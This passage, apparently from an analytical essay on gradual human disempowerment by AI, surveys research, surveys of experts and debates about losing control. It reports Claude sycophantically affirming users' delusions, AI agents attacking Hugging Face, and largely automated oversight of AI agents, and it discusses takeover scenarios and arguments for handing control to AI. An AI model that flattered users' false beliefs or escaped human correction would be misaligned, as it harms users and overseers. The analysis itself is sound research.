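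The objection is right about the seventeenth century, but Charles I knew exactly what Parliament was taking from him. The period after 1688 fits Kulveit's comparison better. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament since 1708, although no law abolished the power to do so. A king who used it now would cause a constitutional crisis. The power became unusable largely because nobody used it, and a human right to overrule AI could become unusable in the same way if people exercised it less and less.

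Persuasion also played a part. Some aristocrats read writers such as Voltaire, who attacked their privileges, and came to agree with them. The objector thought people would be better protected against persuasive AI than the aristocrats were against these writers. Few supporters of the old order could write as well as Voltaire, but AI could produce entertaining arguments for every side. Even if defenders of human control paid for only 1% of what people read, they might still be able to compete.

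Parliament abolished the monarchy in 1649 but restored it in 1660, when the heir was alive and many people still remembered how the old system worked. Memory and surviving institutions can make recovery possible, so a society that wanted to be able to take power back from AI would need to preserve both.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

The largest study of the subject so far, *Who's in Charge?*, looks at individuals. Published in January 2026 by two researchers at Anthropic and two of Kulveit's co-authors, it examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025.

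The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower someone by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their values. A single conversation rarely shows what a person truly values, so the main ratings measure the potential for such harm. One Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

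Severe potential was rare. Severe potential for distorted reality, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

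In severe cases of distorted reality, Claude told users they were right to believe in plots against them or in their own divine missions. It usually agreed emphatically with what a user already suspected, and seldom invented the belief. Other users asked Claude at every step what to write to a partner, and sent its words unchanged.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user who expressed regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

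User ratings are the most relevant evidence on whether people notice. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. So did conversations that showed signs of actual false beliefs, and most of the people affected kept those beliefs. But users gave below-average ratings when they had acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. People seem to notice a message that doesn't sound like them more readily than a false belief.

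In the rated sample, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The study covers one company's chatbot, and because it treats each conversation separately, it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over several months.

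The study also provides little direct evidence about humanity's influence over economies and states. A man who lets Claude write his love letters can still vote, strike and change jobs. The study's contribution to the larger argument is that people can approve of an interaction that weakens their judgement, and that a company could make the problem worse by training its AI on such approval. However, when the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers much.

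### How much have people delegated?

Figures for companies' use of AI vary widely because surveys ask different questions. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) used an AI model to chart the Bureau's regular business survey. In the data published on 22 October 2026, about 41% of American firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 24% of firms with 20 to 49. A year earlier the highest figure was about 13%, but the two numbers aren't comparable because the Bureau had since broadened its question from the use of AI in producing goods and services to its use in any business function.

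*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. If the executives are right, employees are underestimating the risk to their jobs.

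Small businesses show a similar gap between using AI and depending on it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey by the bank Goldman Sachs of 2,473 owners who had attended its training programme. These owners aren't typical, and although 86% of them used AI, only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. Among AI users, the share who relied on it for financial analysis and planning had risen from 18% in 2024 to 42%, and 84% said AI had not changed the size of their workforce.

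Averages can hide losses in one group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records and found that by mid-2025, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. If companies stop hiring beginners, they may not notice a shortage until years later, when experienced staff retire and nobody can replace them.

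Delegation has gone much further in AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

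These figures come from Anthropic's account of its own product. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude then studied how staff did them and rated its own share of the work. An outside check would make the result more convincing.

Anthropic has also delegated much of the supervision. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. Another system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human.

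None of this shows that people have lost influence. A shop owner who hires a manager has delegated most decisions but can still dismiss the manager. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still get where they want with satellite navigation. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment. Whether people at Anthropic had lost influence would depend on whether its managers could stop the agents and have staff take over the work at a price the company could bear.

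Delegating work to AI can still lead to a loss of influence if the people who used to do it forget how. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that people then have to rely on the AI systems to repair themselves when something goes wrong. She recommends "strategic friction", deliberately keeping people involved at set steps even though this slows the work.

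### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for slower development. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted a slower pace but thought companies could manage it themselves. President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

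The people behind these calls mostly feared a sudden danger, in which AI would rapidly improve itself and escape human control. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI had already paused some training after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Unlike an attack, a gradual loss of influence may have no date, victim or culprit.

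The calls are therefore weak evidence that societies respond to slow risks. They do give Jedlička some support, since influential people tried to change AI's course based on what they expected it to become, and the president's reply is an example of countermobilisation. But a social singularity requires a change of direction, and a temporary pause by one company is much less than that. Even a long pause in training new models might do little about gradual disempowerment, because companies could keep replacing people with existing models.

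There are also signs that the slower danger is getting attention. By October 2026 it had reached CBS News, where the founder of a company that tracks robots' abilities named gradual disempowerment as his top worry. Anthropic plans to publish its automation figures regularly, which would let outsiders track at least one kind of delegation.

The response to ozone depletion is a better precedent. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. The harm was slow and worldwide, and countries have largely stopped it. They had advantages that people facing gradual disempowerment might lack: scientists could measure the damage, a small number of companies made the chemicals, and ozone loss did not weaken the governments that had to act.

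### Signs of an irreversible loss

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for culture and politics as well as for the economy. Researchers could track how much popular content is made mainly by AI, how many people have close relationships with AI systems, and how complicated laws have become, since citizens can't easily challenge a law they don't understand. One obstacle is the lack of an agreed outside standard for how well a whole society serves its people.

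Most of these indicators measure how far the process has gone. To call a loss permanent, researchers would also need evidence that people could not undo it. Sienicki and Sienicki use separate measures for how much influence people have now and the chance that they will lose it for good. The right-hand column below lists possible evidence that a loss could not be undone.

| Area | Sign of delegation | Sign that people may be unable to reverse it |
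|---|---|---|
| Companies | AI makes most major decisions | Owners order a change, and the company can't carry it out without collapsing |
| Government | AI drafts most laws and advice | Newly elected governments with clear majorities repeatedly fail to change what the state does |
| Culture | AI produces most of what people read and watch | People who want independent information have no way to obtain or publish it |
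| Security | AI does most police and military work | Authorities stop peaceful opposition everywhere before it can organise |
| Skills | Few people still do the work | Too few experts remain to run essential services or train others |

One failed reform would prove little, because reforms often fail for ordinary reasons such as a lack of votes or money. Failures in one country after another would be much stronger evidence, but would probably come too late to serve as a warning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about armed forces, where small losses of control might escape notice until people had already given up their authority. It suggests long-term studies, which could detect a trend earlier by following the same institutions.

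Governments could also test whether they can still work without AI. Hospitals already practise working on paper in case their computers fail. A tax office could switch off its AI for a week each year and record how much work its staff completed.

Suppose a tax office with 10,000 trained assessors hands all its routine work to AI. It would need 4,000 of them to run the service by hand in an emergency, and new assessors take three years to train. Each year a tenth of the remaining assessors leave, and the office doesn't replace them. After eight years it has about 4,300, and after nine about 3,900, too few to take over. To avoid this, it would have to start training replacements by about the sixth year, when it still has more than 5,000 assessors, taxpayers have noticed nothing wrong, and AI's share of the routine work has been 100% since the first year.

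## Whether peaceful loss of control is an existential catastrophe

People might live long, safe and wealthy lives in a civilisation they no longer steered, just as a tax office that can no longer work without AI may still treat taxpayers fairly. AI systems would decide what the economy produced, what the laws meant and how far humanity spread into space, but nobody would be hungry or afraid. Many people today would gladly choose such a life over their own.

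"Disempowerment" is a poor word for peaceful loss of control because it also covers much worse outcomes, as the AI researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out in an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. His example of a milder outcome was a world in which humans receive less than 1% of all income but have a high standard of living. Barnett thinks peaceful disempowerment could be good, while Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. They disagree about what such a future would contain and how valuable human control is.

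### What comfortable people would lose

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and to achieve them reliably. People can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. In the comfortable future, they could still choose where to live, what to study and whom to marry, but not how much of the Earth to leave wild or whether to create billions of new digital minds.

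The same paper summarises three ways Bales says AI could disempower people. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, AI systems undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. A peaceful and prosperous loss of control is mainly disenfranchisement.

The most serious loss would be the ability to correct mistakes, including moral ones. If a machine had taken permanent charge of the world in 1700 and enforced the values of the people then in power, slavery might still be legal. People today presumably hold some views that their descendants will find equally wrong. A civilisation that could no longer change its goals would keep those errors, however rich it became. A pleasant future could therefore still meet Bostrom's definition, which requires only a permanent and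 drastic curtailment of potential.

People would also depend on the goodwill of whatever was in charge. Barnett replies that everyone already lives with this kind of dependence, since the rest of society could easily rob or kill any one person, but the law protects that person. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asks whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats.

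Turner's question points to a gap in Barnett's comparison. Laws protect weak individuals today largely because other individuals are about as weak and want the same protection. AI systems might enforce property rights among themselves without extending them to people, just as people have not extended property rights to cows.

### How the answer depends on the definition

Greaves's survey of definitions does not cover a comfortable loss of control, but we can apply the definitions to a case where the loss is permanent and people remain safe and rich.

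| What counts as an existential catastrophe | Would a comfortable loss of control count? |
|---|---|
| The premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth | No, because people are still alive |
| An event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the future's value | Nobody can be sure until they see what the AI systems do |
| An event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value | Yes, if the AI systems are likely enough to waste most of the future |
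| A drastic fall in the value of the best future still possible | No, as long as the AI systems might still bring about that future |
| A drastic fall in the value to be expected if humanity acts as well as it can | Yes, if the AI systems would do much worse than people at their best |

Greaves prefers the third definition. She rejects the last one because it assumes that humanity will behave well, whereas many catastrophes, such as a global dictatorship, happen because people behave badly. The choice matters a great deal for disempowerment, because the third definition compares AI with people as they are likely to be, while the last compares it with an ideal humanity.

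Suppose that under human control the future is equally likely to be worth 100 units or 20, so its expected value is 60. Under AI rule it would be worth 100 if the AI systems were benevolent and 0, the same as extinction, if they were not. Losing control would then raise the expected value to 80 if the chance of benevolence were 80%, but lower it to 20 if the chance were 20%. The fall to 20 is a loss of two-thirds, which counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss of expected value but not if it is 90%. The loss would exceed 90% only if the chance of benevolence were below 6%.

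Some people value self-government for its own sake. Greaves's approach can include this, since she allows that losses of things other than welfare could count. But if the rest of the future stayed equally good, losing self-government would be existential only if it made up at least half of the future's value, and few people who value it would claim that much. The case for calling a peaceful loss of control existential therefore depends mostly on what the new rulers might do later.

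Gradual losses create another difficulty, because Greaves's preferred definition applies to single events. If the expected value of the future fell from 60 to 6 in twenty equal steps, each step would remove 2.7 units. No step would remove as much as a third of the remaining value, so none would count as a catastrophe, although together they would destroy 90% of the original value. One solution is to treat the whole process as a single event. Another is to use a definition that Greaves considers but likes less, which compares the objective chances of good and bad futures at two dates. This definition works for periods of any length, but it requires choosing which scientific or everyday theory to use for the chances.

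### Barnett and the declining aristocracy

Barnett takes his main historical comparison from people who fear disempowerment. Duvenaud and *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) both compare humans who own the AI economy to the European aristocrats, who lost their dominance within one or two centuries of the Industrial Revolution. Barnett agrees that humanity will probably decline in the same way, but asks why that would be bad.

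Barnett developed the argument in January 2025, in a discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. The aristocracy lost power as a class, but its members did not necessarily become worse off, because industry made society as a whole richer. Most other people gained, and their interests mattered too. Humans could likewise lose their share of power and still benefit from trade with AI systems. Those systems might also be moral patients, beings whose interests count morally. Barnett considers the line between biological and silicon minds arbitrary and finds the line between sentient and non-sentient minds much more plausible. He compares AI systems to children, whom parents allow to grow up and pursue goals of their own. He concludes that a flourishing AI civilisation might be worth working towards if the change is peaceful and lawful.

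The historical part of the argument is less secure than it looks. In the LessWrong comments on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader says that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others reply that this counts only surviving families and leaves out the French royal family and the Qing dynasty.

Even an aristocrat who lost everything, however, lost it to other people. He could still vote, find work and marry into the new elite, and the governments that replaced his class still had to provide clean water and safe streets because their own supporters needed these too. If all humans lost their influence, those in power might need nothing that humans need. One of the LessWrong commenters doubts that such rulers would be kind. He expects a society to exploit an underclass that is effectively another species, and cites people's treatment of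 animals.

Another commenter accuses Barnett of surrendering in advance, arguing that if people change their values to favour whoever takes over, every takeover becomes desirable by definition. This objection is only partly fair, because Barnett thinks the interests of AI systems would matter whether or not those systems gained power, just as the interests of peasants mattered before they could vote. The commenter also asks whether the AI systems would include humans in their moral circle, which is harder to answer.

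### Successors without experiences

Barnett's argument also depends on AI systems being beings whose flourishing matters. 80,000 Hours warns that AI systems with no conscious experiences might gradually replace people. Such systems could build cities, write symphonies and settle other planets without any of it being good or bad for them.

Greaves reads "humanity" in definitions of existential catastrophe as short for intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. On that reading, AI replacing humans need not be a catastrophe if the AI is sentient as well as intelligent. She adds, crediting Adam Bales with the suggestion, that even AI without any experiences could take over and then create large numbers of other beings with very good lives, in which case most of the future's value might survive.

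If humans lived on comfortably beside an unconscious civilisation, the future would keep some value. But if ten billion people stayed on Earth while machines with no experiences used every other planet within reach, the loss could still be enormous compared with a future in which conscious beings lived on all those planets. The size of the loss would depend on how many good lives the planets could support and whether anyone would otherwise have settled them.

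Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. This uncertainty is a good reason to avoid an irreversible handover, since people who kept control could still hand it over later if they found that the AI systems were conscious. It is also a reason to take the systems' interests seriously in the meantime.

### Would AI govern better than people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. His case doesn't depend on AI having interests of its own. He describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that aligned AI could be better in all these respects. It might also get people more of what they want and so increase their effective control. He thinks people may reasonably come to see human decision-making as a security risk, and compares it to letting a ten-year-old make big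 decisions.

People sometimes gain control by giving up decisions. A patient who follows a good surgeon's advice has more control over her health than one who operates on herself. But she can change surgeons, and a ten-year-old eventually grows up. Davidson's argument supports extensive delegation to AI that people have strong evidence to trust, but it doesn't show that they should give up the ability to take the decisions back.

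Human control can also be wrong in itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* recounts an argument by Nyholm (2022) that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. If some AI systems turn out to be persons, keeping them under complete human control could be a serious injustice. Vacek (2023) replied that limited but considerable control over AI would be desirable. People could perhaps keep control of their own laws, land and future without owning every AI system, just as two countries can each govern themselves without ruling the other.

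### A willing handover

80,000 Hours suggests that humanity might one day be happy to leave the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants, but contrasts this with an unintended handover that few people would endorse. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* also accepts that succession by AI need not mean doom, but says a good outcome would be very hard to achieve, especially if people lose control by accident.

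If the process of losing control to AI leads people to endorse it, their endorsement is weak evidence that the loss is not a catastrophe. Davidson imagines a society in which people profit from deploying AI that pursues its own preferences. They come to believe that making paperclips may be a good use of resources if an AI prefers it, and that they are in no position to judge. By their own earlier standards, the AI is pursuing nothing of value. In a referendum, that society might overwhelmingly support the handover, although people fifty years earlier would have voted against it.

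Later approval of a handover carries some weight, because people can change their minds for good reasons. A handover would be more convincing if people chose it while they could still refuse, with advice from AI that had no stake in the result, and after a trial period that they could end. Future generations could not take part in the choice, but this is true of every lasting decision, including a decision to keep AI out of power forever.

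Even a free and informed choice to hand control to AI systems could turn out to be a catastrophe. If everyone mistakenly believed that their AI successors were conscious, the future would lose as much value as if those systems had seized power. Consent removes the objection that somebody took people's future from them, but it doesn't guarantee that they chose the right successors.

### A test with two parts

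Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, people are permanently disempowered when they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it.

Meaningful influence requires that people can use suitable institutions to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. Nobody has to supervise each decision or understand each machine. Sienicki and Sienicki add that calling the result existential also involves judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests people's institutions represent.

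The test gives different answers for three prosperous societies, none of which is an example of theirs.

| Society | Have people lost meaningful influence? | Have they permanently lost the means to restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| A benevolent AI government that people can dismiss | No | No |
| A benevolent AI government that people cannot dismiss | Yes, if they also can't change its goals or decisions | Yes, if nothing else could ever remove it or force it to share power |
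| A society ruled by market competition between AI systems | Yes, if laws and spending no longer change what the systems do | Yes, if people can never again change the rules of competition |

In the first society, AI may make every daily decision, but voters can replace it. For that right to work in practice, another AI system or enough trained officials must be ready to take over, and the governing AI must be unable to block the vote. If it would leave only because it chose to respect the result, people would have influence as long as it remained benevolent and might have no remedy afterwards.

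The second society could be just as pleasant to live in, yet it meets both conditions. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe on Greaves's preferred definition depends on how long the benevolence is likely to last. Suppose an AI government has a 0.1% chance each year of turning against people's interests. If nobody can dismiss it, the chance that it does so within a thousand years is about 63%. If people would notice and replace a bad government nine times out of ten, the chance of being stuck with one by then falls to about 10%.

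But voters can make mistakes too. If they had a 0.2% chance each year of replacing a good government with a bad one that they could not remove, having the right to dismiss the government would be more dangerous than not having it. Davidson's low opinion of human judgement matters most here, because someone who shares it might prefer the second society, provided people had extremely strong evidence of the AI's motives before they gave up the power to remove it.

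In the third society there is no government to trust or dismiss. People could close one AI company, but its competitors would take over its business. People live well only because competition happens to leave them enough, and no one has decided that it should. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Dan Hendrycks (2023) that evolutionary pressure generally favours selfish species, probably including future AI. 80,000 Hours also fears that fierce Darwinian competition between digital agents could remove most of the future's value. This society is therefore the most likely of the three to be an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition, even if its people are the richest.

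Permanence is also hardest to establish in this society. A government that can't be dismissed may have built defences that outsiders could examine, but a market has no single barrier that keeps people out of power. A century of failed attempts to regulate the market would show that regaining control was difficult, but somebody would still have to explain why the next attempt, perhaps by all countries together, could not succeed. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapsed civilisation's failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that it never will, and the same is true of people who have lost control of a market.

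## How much priority gradual outcomes should get

People who agree that a gradual loss of control could be an existential catastrophe can still disagree about how many researchers should work on it. In 2002 Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Under this rule, reducing the chance of gradual disempowerment by one percentage point is worth as much as reducing the chance of a takeover by one point, but one of these reductions may take far fewer resources than the other.

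Bostrom thought the risk of an extinction-level asteroid impact was very small, yet he suggested more funding for the organisations that map asteroids, because mapping is cheap. He also wrote that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if people can do a lot to change its probability. The value of extra work on a risk therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how much humanity would lose, how far the work can reduce the risk, and how much others are already doing.

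### What experts have estimated

The best-known survey figures combine sudden and gradual outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and asked some of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, and a minority of much higher answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Someone who gives takeover a 4% chance and gradual disempowerment 1% would give the same answer as someone who believes the reverse, so the result can't show how to divide effort between the two outcomes.

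The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard University event began, its audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly reworded version of the question. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, did separate the scenarios. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of five causes was:

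- a single hostile AI system that quickly takes over the world
- several influence-seeking systems that fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's abrupt story
- AI that pursues easily measured goals, as in his slow story
- a war made worse by AI
- deliberate misuse of AI

The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. As a group, the respondents considered the slow scenario about as likely as the fast takeover, but they disagreed widely with one another. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios a probability of 10% or less. Their median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

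The wording may have distorted the figure for the slow story in both directions. Clarke and colleagues excluded cases where it ended in one of the two takeover scenarios, although Christiano expected it to end in a robot takeover. This makes the figure too low for anyone who thinks the slow decline would do the decisive damage. Clarke and colleagues also described the slow story as a permanent loss of "some influence", which may have raised the figure because it is much more plausible than a loss of all influence.

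The survey is now six years old. When it was taken, 69% of respondents had already lowered their estimate for the single fast takeover since entering the field, perhaps because they had come to expect something else to go wrong first.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures, but for much less severe outcomes. The figures come from 272 experts, consulted in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. A stock market crash could meet that standard without endangering humanity.

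| Risk | Chance of catastrophe under existing practices | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The category closest to gradual disempowerment is "loss of human agency", which includes handing key decisions to AI. The experts did not rate it among the five most severe risks. But five years is a short time for a gradual process, and Saeri and colleagues warn that their severity scale may suit attacks better than slow social change. There is some sign of this in their results, where overreliance on AI ranked 20th out of 24 for severity but 8th when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The experts may have been worrying about harms that the scale missed, or overrating a danger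 outside their own field.

Other forecasts cover only the early stages of a gradual loss. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This would take political influence from many people, but countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before.

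These figures don't directly give the probability of a gradual existential catastrophe, but multiplying the 5% median from Grace and colleagues by the roughly 10% that Clarke and colleagues found for the slow story gives about 0.5%. The calculation is crude because it combines different people's answers to different questions. Critch estimated a 50% probability that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, which is a hundred times higher. With so much disagreement about the probability alone, nobody can say precisely how much effort the problem deserves.

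### Ten times less likely than what?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that a future in which researchers solve technical alignment but *all* humans still lose their power is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Either of those could also happen gradually, so his guess is not a reason to give gradual outcomes a tenth of the priority.

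Davidson finds one gradual scenario much more convincing than the rest. In it, markets, competition and cultural change disempower most people without anyone having to seize power, while the few who own capital and control AI stay in charge. He counts the result as power concentration, although it arises through the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that misaligned AI and power concentration each have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that Davidson's narrow scenario has a 1% chance. Suppose also that 30% of the catastrophes from power concentration would be gradual, and that 10% of those from misaligned AI would involve mildly misaligned systems that never sought power. Gradual catastrophes would then have a total probability of 5% (3% from power concentration, 1% from misaligned AI and 1% from Davidson's narrow scenario),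 and sudden ones 16% (7% from power concentration and 9% from misaligned AI). Someone who accepted Davidson's factor of ten could therefore think that sudden catastrophe was only about three times as likely as gradual catastrophe.

### Where extra effort would do most

The first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more per person than the thousandth. One simple way to represent this is to assume that each doubling of effort removes the same amount of risk. The value of a little more work is then proportional to

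$$\frac{p \times L \times t}{E}$$

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *L* is the loss compared with extinction, *t* is tractability (how much of the risk a doubling of effort removes) and *E* is the effort people already make.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sudden risk has a probability of 10%, a loss of 1 and a current effort of 10, while a gradual risk has a probability of 1%, a loss of 0.5 and a current effort of 0.2. If both are equally tractable, more work scores 0.1 × 1 / 10 = 0.010 on the sudden risk and 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.025 on the gradual risk. The next researcher would do two and a half times as much good by working on the gradual risk, even though the sudden risk has twenty times the expected loss.

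This advantage shrinks as more people work on the neglected risk. Once effort on the gradual risk reaches 0.5, both scores are 0.010 and there is no reason to keep favouring it, even though the sudden risk would still receive twenty times as much effort. So a person can say without contradiction that gradual outcomes deserve more work than they get and that most researchers should work on something else.

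The result changes easily if the assumptions do:

| Assumption | Score for more work on the gradual risk (sudden: 0.010) | Effort at which the scores are equal (now 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Work on the gradual risk is a fifth as effective | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| The gradual risk matters only if the world survives the sudden one | 0.0225 | 0.45 |
| Both of these changes | 0.0045 | 0.09 |
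| The gradual loss is only a tenth as bad as extinction | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| The gradual catastrophe has a probability of 5% | 0.125 | 2.5 |

Counting the gradual risk only in worlds that survive the sudden risk makes little difference here, because 90% of worlds do. The adjustment is correct only if the 1% is the chance of a gradual catastrophe *given* survival. If the 1% already allows for the possibility that a sudden catastrophe comes first, reducing it again counts that possibility twice.

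Tractability matters much more, and it is the factor with the least evidence. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts which measures would work. Their figures imply that pragmatic mitigations would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 44% for dangerous capabilities and 39% for power centralisation. This is only weak evidence that power centralisation, the slower danger, is nearly as tractable, because each expert may have imagined different policies and power can also become centralised suddenly.

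The formula is least reliable for very neglected problems. It implies that the value of the next hour of work approaches infinity as current effort approaches zero. This is absurd, because the first people in a new field may spend years finding out which questions are worth asking. Work on gradual disempowerment is still at roughly this stage, whereas someone who wants to prevent a takeover can already join established research on detecting deception or controlling AI agents.

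### The 80,000 Hours assessment

80,000 Hours labels its profile of gradual disempowerment "exploratory" and says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are and what would help. It still concludes, without using numbers, that the problem is potentially very important and that some people should probably focus on it, mainly by researching it.

The profile gives four reasons why someone might not find the problem pressing. Each would lower a different part of the calculation:

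| Counterargument | Effect on the value of more work |
|---|---|
| If humanity avoids the other risks from AI, advanced AI will help it solve this one | Work done today adds less |
| AI systems that aren't scheming are very unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe | Lower probability |
| There may be no good solutions | Lower tractability |
| Gradual disempowerment might be good, or nearly as good as other futures | Smaller loss |

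Because the factors multiply, a sceptic who is nearly certain of any one of the four counterarguments can dismiss the problem. Finding all four moderately convincing has almost the same effect. If each counterargument halved the value of more work, the score of 0.025 would fall to about 0.0016, far below the score for the sudden risk. Someone who wants to give gradual outcomes high priority therefore needs a reasonable answer to all four.

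The field appears to be small. 80,000 Hours names four organisations where people might do relevant research: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (which led the work on the original paper), Forethought Research, Rethink Priorities and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. One rough estimate puts total spending on AI safety at about $100 million a year, but it doesn't separate work on gradual outcomes from the rest. Clarke and colleagues found in 2020 that the single fast takeover had received far more scrutiny than other scenarios their respondents considered about equally likely.

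Attention has grown since then, as coverage in the 2026 International AI Safety Report and on CBS News shows, but this coverage doesn't indicate how many people are working on remedies.

### Can the work wait?

Davidson thinks people should leave most work on gradual outcomes until later. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AI systems or people will be resisting any response. A gradual loss gives people time to see what is going wrong, and they could use powerful AI to help fix it. If everyone were losing everything, they would also have a very strong incentive to act.

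Invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose a year of research in 2040 will achieve ten times as much as a year now, because AI will do most of it. Even if there is a 40% chance that the results will come too late to be useful, the later year is worth six times as much on average. Working now is better only if that chance exceeds 90%.

The calculation is convincing only for work that AI can do later. It doesn't apply to records, for example. If researchers in 2040 want to know how much ministers' reliance on AI has grown, somebody has to measure it in 2026. It also doesn't apply to measures that depend on bargaining power, because people generally find it easier to keep influence than to regain it. Workers can demand a share in the profits of automation while companies still need them, and governments can require human approval of important decisions while officials still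 know how to work without AI.

Davidson's argument also assumes that the AI systems doing the later work will be trustworthy, which he expects unless they are severely misaligned. But he thinks the gradual threat is most distinctive when AI is mildly but persistently misaligned. An AI adviser that tells people what they want to hear might not sabotage research on disempowerment, but it might tell them there is little to study.

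Early action may also be hard to bring about. If millions of people who can see the problem in the 2040s cannot persuade their governments to act, a few dozen researchers who can only predict it may do no better today. A small group that foresaw online disinformation in 1990 would probably have struggled to get anyone to prepare for it, although it would have had the advantage that no social media companies existed yet to oppose new rules.

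It makes sense to prioritize work on gradual outcomes by type. Work on measurement, legal protections and preserving skills needs to start early, while research that later AI could do faster can mostly wait. The early effort would then be fairly small, and its results would help people judge when to do more.

### Good stories and dull ones

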